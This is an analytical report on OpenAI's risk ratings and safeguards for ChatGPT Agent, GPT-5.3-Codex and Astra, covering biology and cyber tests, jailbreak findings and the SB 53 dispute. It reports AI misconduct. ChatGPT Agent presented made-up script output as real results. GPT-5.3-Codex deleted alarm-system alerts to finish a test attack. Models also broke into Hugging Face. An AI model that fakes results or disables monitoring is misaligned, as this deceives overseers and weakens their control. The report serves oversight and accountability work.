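### A rating without proof

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It chose the High rating as a precaution because its earlier models had been close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. It argued that improvements that might each look minor could together push a model over the threshold.

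*GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes a post in which Boaz Barak of OpenAI called ChatGPT Agent the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that a release without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

The framework gives OpenAI enough discretion to choose a precautionary rating, but it would also have let OpenAI rate the model below High, as it had done with o3 three months earlier.

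### What the biology tests found

OpenAI ran most of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it had trained not to refuse. The table compares ChatGPT Agent with experts and with o3.

| Test | Expert score | ChatGPT Agent | Comparison with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above 20% at every stage | o3 also above 20% |
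| 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments that went wrong | 40% (average) | Above 40% | No higher than earlier models |
| 108 short-answer questions on errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below 42% | Higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between 63% and 80% | o3 still had the top score in August 2025 |
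| Ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature | – | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 correct |

The first four tests show little progress. The ten hard questions show some, but SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that asked them, had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. A model with the same overall ability as o3 but slightly different strengths would also have tended to do better on them.

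SecureBio's hands-on testing is more informative. Eight of its staff tried the helpful-only model and found it about as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that required combining many sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user. Two virologists on the team spent about ten hours testing it and found it could handle background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single request.

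When ChatGPT Agent couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results. Partway through SecureBio's tests, it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches, and its scores fell below o3's. Some of the results may therefore understate what it could do.

OpenAI asked seven other experts to use the model for three to five hours each. The experts scored its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average and thought it would most help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. They also found errors that could lead a semi-experienced user to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. They considered a resourceful, persistent novice the real threat.

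These findings support a precautionary rating but don't prove that the model met the threshold. None of the tests involved a novice making anything in a laboratory, and many were written questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that about half of OpenAI's biological risk evaluations were automatically graded question sets. Results from such tests are easy to compare between models, but fixing a protocol on paper requires only some of the skills needed to carry it out.

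### The trial with novices

OpenAI did run one trial with novices, though it tested the product with its safeguards in place. A contractor recruited people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes on producing either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax. They could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT Agent for the other.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent |
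|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large benefit, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. It then tested whether the benefit was larger than that, and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values this close to 1 are good evidence that the benefit was smaller than 0.6 standard deviations, but they don't show that there was no benefit. People scored almost six points higher on abrin with ChatGPT Agent, and the trial was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

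The participants used an early version of the product with safeguards, so the result is some evidence that the safeguards worked but much weaker evidence about the model's underlying ability. The participants may also have known less than the framework's "novice", who has a basic *relevant* background.

### Should o3 have been High too?

OpenAI reported in its April 2025 system card for o3 that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but it still rated o3 below High. Stein-Perlman objected in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI never explained why, or what result would have led to a High rating. He thought the scores seemed to suggest that o3 had dangerous abilities, and certainly didn't rule them out.

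OpenAI's o3 beat the average virologist and the 80th-percentile expert on practical knowledge, but not the experts' consensus answers. An outside test gave a clearer result. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on difficult questions about virology experiments, while expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% in their own specialties, and that o3 outperformed 94% of these experts.

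OpenAI could explain ChatGPT Agent's higher rating by citing SecureBio's finding that it was better than o3 at research. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High in August while still describing o3 as below High. SecureBio found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5, the helpful-only versions of the two models scored 46.6% and 47.3% on SecureBio's hardest biology questions, and 0.825 and 0.830 on a long virology design task.

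If a precautionary rating was right for GPT-5, it was probably right for o3. OpenAI seems to have become more cautious between April and July without reconsidering o3. The framework leaves the rating to OpenAI's judgement, so OpenAI didn't clearly break a promise, but the case shows how much that judgement determines when its obligations begin.

Although o3 was rated below High, OpenAI had given it a monitor to block dangerous biological answers. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours producing 309 unsafe conversations, and OpenAI's simulation found that the monitor would have missed only four of them. The simulation didn't include attackers who change tactics after a block. Because o3 was below High, OpenAI did not have to prepare a Safeguards Report or show that the protections were sufficient.

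### The safeguards, layer by layer

OpenAI first worked out with biosecurity experts how an attacker might use ChatGPT Agent. It concluded that causing severe harm would take weeks or months of persistent questioning. It then sorted biological content into three groups: help with weapons, which has almost no legitimate use; detailed help with techniques that could be used for medicine or weapons; and general scientific explanation.

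OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to give only high-level answers about techniques with both legitimate and harmful uses. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, the classifier passes it to a slower reasoning model, which checks whether an answer is safe to show. These checks cover all of ChatGPT Agent's traffic, including users' messages, the model's use of tools and its final answers.

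OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, to find people trying to misuse the product. It can ban their accounts, tries to stop them returning under new ones, and may inform the police in extreme cases. OpenAI tested this process by running two days of its red-teamers' conversations through it without special treatment. The system queued every active red-teamer for human review, and OpenAI's staff banned them all.

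OpenAI expected people to find new jailbreaks after launch, so it assigned a team to fix them quickly and opened a bounty programme to researchers it had invited or accepted. To succeed, a researcher must get past a series of biological safety challenges with a single jailbreak strategy. This focuses the programme on universal jailbreaks, which are the most useful to an attacker who needs many answers over several weeks. The bounty also gives people a reason to report a jailbreak to OpenAI before publishing it.

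OpenAI published success rates for three of the automated protections. Recall is the share of dangerous or relevant material that a filter catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Protection | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% safe answers |
| Trained behaviour | Risky prompts resembling real use | 96.9% safe answers |
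| Topic classifier | Material resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult cases | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision |

The monitor's 83.8% isn't directly comparable to the 98.7% OpenAI reported for o3, because OpenAI's test for ChatGPT Agent included jailbreaks that had already fooled an earlier version of the monitor.

### How the rates combine

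No single layer is close to perfect, so the protection depends on how well they work together. Suppose attackers send 1,000 prompts as difficult as the red-teamers', and that each layer's failures are independent of the others':

- The model answers 879 safely and gives 121 unsafe answers.
- The topic classifier recognises 96% of those 121 as biology, or about 116, and misses about 5.
- The reasoning monitor blocks 83.8% of the 116, or about 97, and misses about 19.
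- About 24 unsafe answers reach the attackers.

The combined layers stop 97.6% of the dangerous requests. By the same calculation, they stop about 99.4% when the prompts resemble real use. Neither figure is near the standard Heidecke described, though he was also counting on human reviewers to catch what the automated systems missed.

The independence assumption is probably too generous to OpenAI. A disguise that gets the model to answer, such as replacing biological terms with code words, may also hide the topic from the classifier. In the worst case, the filters would block none of the 121 unsafe answers. The rates also come from different sets of material, and OpenAI tested the classifier on ordinary traffic, which is easier to recognise than an attack.

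Some features make the real system stronger than the calculation suggests. It checks each exchange at several points, and the monitor's test cases were unusually hard. An attacker would also trigger about four blocks for every unsafe answer. Those blocks matter because even a 2.4% success rate gives someone who can try 30 times about an even chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Account bans prevent those repeated attempts, so the system depends heavily on how quickly OpenAI bans people and how easily they can open new accounts, but OpenAI published no figures for either.

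### What the attackers found

Before the launch, OpenAI asked 16 red-teamers, each with a PhD relevant to biosafety, to try to extract dangerous information from the product with its safeguards in place. They made 179 submissions, of which they considered 110 unsafe and flagged 69 for further review. In 25 of those 69, the model had been too cautious about a harmless question.

Sixteen of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI said it had either fixed each one or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it didn't say how many fell into each group. The breakdown matters because reclassifying an answer as acceptable lowers the count of flaws without making the product safer.

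The safety organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent. It found three ways past some of the defences, but none past all of them. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could be a single point of failure. FAR.AI still thought ChatGPT Agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. UK AISI, which had much deeper access, found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI patched them all.

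### Praise for the safeguards and doubts about security

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published a very favourable response by its consultant Nikki Teran, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence and for publishing so much about its methods. But she said the real test would be performance over the following months, and asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would notice a serious attacker.

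Stein-Perlman partly agreed. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), written after GPT-5 came out, he said OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their protections against misuse were fairly robust. He thought that Google DeepMind had revealed almost nothing about its protections and that xAI's claims were dubious.

He was much more critical of OpenAI's security. The framework requires a long list of controls for High models, including strict limits on employees' access, round-the-clock monitoring and regular independent audits. OpenAI gave security two short paragraphs in the system card, and much of the wording repeated its June announcement. The company named general methods such as access control and monitoring, but did not say explicitly that it met the High standard or which kinds of attackers it could keep out.

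Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI's security was slightly above level 2 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. He thought level 3 was appropriate for models of that time, because criminals might steal a model and publish it.

OpenAI's general explanation for leaving things out is that its internal Safeguards Report contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the details of its defences secret, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't say which standard it had met or who had checked. The framework calls for OpenAI to periodically publish a summary of the main results of its security audits, which it could do without describing any weakness.

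### A model OpenAI could not take back

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent do not work on such models. Users can run the models without OpenAI's filters, have no accounts for OpenAI to ban, and can retrain the models to stop refusing. If gpt-oss had reached High capability in biology, OpenAI's only obvious way to keep its promise would have been to withhold the weights.

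Under the framework, OpenAI should take retraining into account when it plans to release weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how the company did this for the larger of the two models. They imagined an attacker who had good technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

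OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. Then they trained it on biological questions and on using a web browser, which had helped earlier models in similar tests. They also had o3 insert errors into real laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them, because gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts on that task.

The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it was about as good as o3 on average and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Similar training for hacking achieved little, as the model still scored below o3 and could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

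OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either area. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The release therefore probably added little to what an attacker could already download. The added risk may have been smaller than this comparison suggests, because Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the competing models.

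The experiment was a serious attempt to find the worst case, and OpenAI published enough detail for others to criticise it. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker might have better training data or software, or might restore the biological material that OpenAI had partly removed from the model's original training. They also warned that comparing each release only with existing models could let models reach the High level in small steps without anyone noticing.

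The weak point is the comparison with o3. Wallace and colleagues treated o3 as safely below High, so a model that didn't exceed it looked acceptable. But OpenAI rated GPT-5 High that same month, and SecureBio found GPT-5 similar to o3. By that more cautious standard, the retrained gpt-oss was close to the High threshold and possibly over it. OpenAI clearly kept its promise to test the model as an attacker might modify it. Whether it also kept its promise not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards depends on how o3 should have been rated.

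### From GPT-5 to specialised biology models

OpenAI kept the precautionary approach for GPT-5, even though the model showed no clear progress in biology over o3. With its protections on, GPT-5's reasoning version refused every prompt in SecureBio's long-form and agent tests. No single layer did as well for ChatGPT Agent, but SecureBio was measuring the model's abilities and did not try as hard as a red-teamer would to get around its refusals.

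The safeguards also hindered legitimate scientists, who sometimes need the detailed answers OpenAI withholds. In July 2025 the company was planning a "trusted access" programme to give vetted users in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of ChatGPT Agent that would still block help with weapons.

*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised in biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. OpenAI said in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would pay for trusted developers to use the model for work such as detecting outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures. This carries out much of the 2025 plan, but it also makes safety depend partly on how well OpenAI vets its customers, because a careless or compromised customer could do more harm with a specialised model than an ordinary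 user could with ChatGPT.

For general models, the most consequential ratings of 2026 were in cybersecurity. When OpenAI released Astra, the new threshold it announced was for hacking.

### Did OpenAI keep its word?

OpenAI had promised the safeguards in April 2025 and described most of them in June, so it committed itself before the launch. Its protections against misuse were running on the first day, as the framework required. It may well have kept its security promises, but there is too little public evidence to confirm this.

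Outsiders can confirm more about this commitment than about most of OpenAI's promises. SecureBio, FAR.AI and UK AISI all worked on the model or its protections, and anyone can check that the product refuses obvious requests. But the published rates and the novice trial come from OpenAI alone. No outsider has shown that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI has never said what failure rate would be too high.

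OpenAI's own evidence would have allowed it to describe ChatGPT Agent as on the cusp of High capability, as it had described o3, and few outsiders could have proved it wrong. It chose the High rating even though the product would then sometimes refuse harmless questions from biologists. About a third of the monitor's flags in the difficult test were false alarms. The sacrifice was limited, because biologists are a small share of ChatGPT's users and OpenAI did not report delaying the launch.

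## The first model rated High in cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that can work on long programming tasks with little supervision. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. As with ChatGPT Agent, the company chose the rating as a precaution and had protections against misuse running at launch. But in cybersecurity the framework also calls for protection against a model that misbehaves inside OpenAI, and OpenAI acknowledged on launch day that its internal monitoring would not meet that standard. The company says the requirement didn't apply to this model, but a watchdog group says it did and that OpenAI broke California law by ignoring it.

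### What the High rating requires

A model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many serious attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. For a model at this level, OpenAI listed three protective measures in version 2 of the framework:

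- security controls, so that nobody steals the model
- safeguards against misuse, before people outside the company can use it
- safeguards against misalignment, for "large-scale internal deployment"

OpenAI also said it would contribute to better tools and policies for cyberdefence.

A High rating in biology doesn't require the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI added them for cybersecurity because a model good at hacking might get past the sandboxes and monitors that constrain it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk.

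### Evidence for the rating

In November 2025, in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was more cautious, stating that the company had no definitive evidence of High capability but couldn't rule it out.

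OpenAI based the rating on three tests, one for each skill it had found in past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass the threshold on all three.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Finding and exploiting flaws | About equal | About equal |
| CVE-Bench: 34 challenges based on real flaws in web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
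| Cyber Range: 15 attacks on simulated networks | Carrying out a whole attack | 53% | 80% |

The only large improvement was on the Cyber Range, where the new model passed 12 scenarios and the old one passed eight. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the new model's 80% pass rate doesn't mean that a typical attack would work 80% of the time.

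In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the exercise stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the attack. OpenAI hadn't intended this to be possible. The model had instructions to attack the network, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary work, but it shows some ability to disable monitoring.

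However, the security company Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex a separate set of realistic multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of them. OpenAI also considered its own three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The company could therefore have reasonably argued for a lower rating, and it deserves credit for rating the model High anyway.

### Safeguards against misuse

Cybersecurity is harder to police than biology because defenders need many of the same techniques as attackers. Someone hired to test a company's network by breaking into it does much the same work as a criminal. OpenAI trained the model to help with ordinary security questions, to hold back some detail on riskier techniques, and to refuse to help with clearly harmful acts such as stealing passwords from someone else's system.

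OpenAI combined this with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Any logged-in user had the advanced abilities by default, but people who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep them. OpenAI also sent some risky requests to a less capable model, and it could restrict or ban accounts. Even verified users could lose access if they repeatedly asked for help with harmful acts.

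As it did for biology, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out relevant conversations and a slower reasoning model to judge them. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers. About three-quarters of the answers it flagged in that test were false alarms. OpenAI had chosen to catch more dangerous content even though this meant more false alarms, and it admitted that sorting through them could delay its staff in finding real attackers.

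Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking this monitor, using earlier models. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, 14 partial ones, and 132 confirmed cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. OpenAI said it would fix the jailbreaks but decided they were no reason to delay the release, because other safeguards remained.

GPT-5.3-Codex is one of the models that OpenAI gave to government testers at both CAISI and UK AISI before release. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on 77.8% of the harmful requests OpenAI had supplied. An ordinary attacker who made that many tries would risk losing their account, but the monitor still performed poorly.

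OpenAI revealed much less about security. Its short account in the system card still referred to protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", which suggests it had reused text from July 2025. OpenAI didn't say whether its security met the framework's High standard.

### The complaint under SB 53

OpenAI began monitoring its staff's use of models like GPT-5.3-Codex about five months before the release. The monitoring covered all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through standard software. But it examined what the model had done only afterwards. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring therefore couldn't prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require. OpenAI did think it gave some evidence that the model was rarely misaligned.

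The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaint five days after the release.

The group argued that this was also illegal. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe, but the public can't sue to enforce the framework requirement.

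SB 53 largely lets the company decide what its framework says. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because OpenAI could have changed its rules before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the misalignment safeguards are needed only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in OpenAI's tests, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had only recently noticed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

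### What the framework's wording supports

A table in the framework lists the capability, the associated risk and the "risk-specific safeguard guidelines" for each threshold. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the description of the risk, but the entry for misalignment safeguards has no such condition. That entry applies to large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability, and OpenAI didn't dispute that it was using GPT-5.3-Codex on that scale.

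OpenAI can still reasonably argue that it meant the safeguards to address particular risks. If a model can't act independently for long enough to sabotage the company, the misalignment safeguards may have nothing to prevent. The word "guidelines" also suggests some flexibility.

But another part of the framework makes this reading hard to accept. It lists the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and one is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. Lack of autonomy is therefore one way to *meet* the requirement, and OpenAI would have to make that case in a Safeguards Report.

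The entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any Tracked Category. This is weaker support for the Midas Project because OpenAI labelled it a "potential response" and may have meant it only for models that already have long-range autonomy. Read literally, it would have applied to ChatGPT Agent too.

OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was thin, which weakens any argument that its tests and the advisory group's opinion were equivalent to a report. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. CAISI had meanwhile seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work.

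The definitions of long-range autonomy and High cyber capability also overlap. The framework describes long-range autonomy as carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. One of the two routes to High cyber capability is automating an attack from start to finish, and OpenAI said it couldn't rule that out for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two abilities aren't identical, because long-range autonomy can include deceiving people along the way. Still, a company that can't rule out automated attacks should hesitate to rule out long-range autonomy. OpenAI took precautions when it was uncertain about the model's hacking ability, but it treated its uncertainty about autonomy as a reason not to act.

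The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule, but it published a broader one and explained the difference only on the day it released the model.

It is less certain whether OpenAI also broke the law. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law. In May 2026, OpenAI named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as that framework, but it is unclear which document had that status in February. If it was the Preparedness Framework, the complaint is strong.

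The newer document would make a similar complaint harder to bring. It covers internal use only "in some cases", and OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory. It repeats the High cyber threshold almost word for word but doesn't specifically require misalignment safeguards. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so the stricter promise still exists, but California may no longer be able to enforce it under SB 53.

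### What happened next

The complaint led to no public enforcement action. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, but the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53.

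OpenAI promised in February to make its intended meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. Six months later, it had not revised the document but still promised to do so.

OpenAI soon extended GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards against misuse to other models. In March, it built on them to apply High cyber protections to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

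The dispute over autonomy returned in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Johnston, who said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI's spokesperson promised a review and a technical report. The incident can't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, and it happened during a test, which may not count as large-scale internal deployment. But it showed that a model with these skills could get past OpenAI's own controls.

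SB 53 barely covered such an event and did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in, but the company did so anyway. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposal covered only conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

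By September OpenAI had the kind of monitoring it had lacked in February. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's reasoning and actions and can automatically stop unauthorised activity, both inside the company and in its products. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

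### A promise kept in part

OpenAI made all three commitments in April 2025, well before the release. It kept the one on misuse, at least in the sense that substantial safeguards existed on the first day, although outsiders broke them fairly easily. It gave too little information for anyone to judge whether it kept the one on security. It probably broke the one on misalignment, and the stronger monitoring came months late.

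Outsiders can check this case unusually well, largely because OpenAI disclosed so much. It published the UK testers' jailbreak, its own monitor's failures and the admission about internal monitoring that its critics relied on. A less open company might have left out that admission, which would have made the Midas Project's argument much weaker.

The High rating meant more false alarms for security professionals and identity checks for some of them. The misalignment safeguards would have burdened OpenAI's own work more. Constantin put the computing overhead of the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the July break-in at about 20%.

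## The Critical cybersecurity rating and the pause on Astra

In August 2026, six months after it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the next level, Critical. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. OpenAI probably gave up more to keep this promise than any other it appears to have kept. But it paused only part of the work, and it had not updated its framework first, although it had said it expected to.

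### What Critical means in cybersecurity

An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to break into a system. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, a model has Critical capability in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Given tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, without human help.
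- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

In the framework, OpenAI warned that a Critical model could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. The danger starts before release, because a thief could steal the model or the model could attack something by itself. The main rule for Critical models therefore requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

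### From the first warning to the release

After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

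On 18 August OpenAI reported that it had also paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

These announcements cover several different pauses, which are easy to confuse.

| What OpenAI paused | Reason | When work resumed |
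|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face break-in | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra | Strengthening its research systems after the break-in | After two weeks |
| Larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra | Setting higher safety and security requirements for training | 28 August for the large run |
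| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Possible Critical rating | As each piece of work complied |

The two-week pause was therefore not the halt that the framework requires for a Critical model. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused that training to strengthen its training infrastructure after the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. The slowdown had also begun before the announcement about Astra. Earlier that week, OpenAI's Michael Dalton told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

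OpenAI has not always distinguished between the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as causes of its new safeguards. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told reporters the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In Astra's system card, however, OpenAI said it first introduced strict controls to fix weaknesses that the break-in had exposed, then strengthened them when it found that Astra might be Critical.

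The run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so it probably wasn't what delayed the version released six days later. The possible Critical rating affected that version more directly. It led OpenAI to encrypt saved copies of the model, restrict access to them, and add alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

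### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. The table shows two of OpenAI's own tests and two by the security company Irregular.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Working out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code, with four attempts at each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Breaking 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
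| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Long attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 into working exploits. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated because Astra could have seen the flaws in training. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

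A more realistic test came closer to the framework's definition. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, along with ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but couldn't suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra broke out of the browser's protections and ran its own code after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the defences in the official public release, so they asked Astra to try that one. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to build an exploit for the operating system that gave an ordinary user full control.

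These impressive results don't settle whether Astra meets the definition, which refers to "many" well-defended systems and flaws of every severity. OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system in that test. Irregular found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

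OpenAI could therefore have made a reasonable case for keeping Astra at High, where the rule on halting development would not have applied. Instead, on 7 August it treated Astra as Critical because it could not rule out that level of risk, just as it had earlier treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High. By 1 September it had stated without qualification that Astra met the Critical threshold.

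### How well the safeguards worked in tests

OpenAI had to guard against two dangers: people using Astra for attacks, and Astra carrying out an attack that nobody had asked for.

For the first, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for Sol. The 95% confidence intervals are 88.4–94.4% and 53.9–64.1%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI tested both models without the classifiers and other protections its products use, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

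But the comparison exaggerates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI used other AI models to write the jailbreaks and had instructed them to defeat its earlier models. On the corresponding test for high-risk biology, Sol refused only 5.8% of requests and Astra refused 97.3%, but Sol is clearly not that compliant in ordinary use. As one precaution against a misleading result for Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training.

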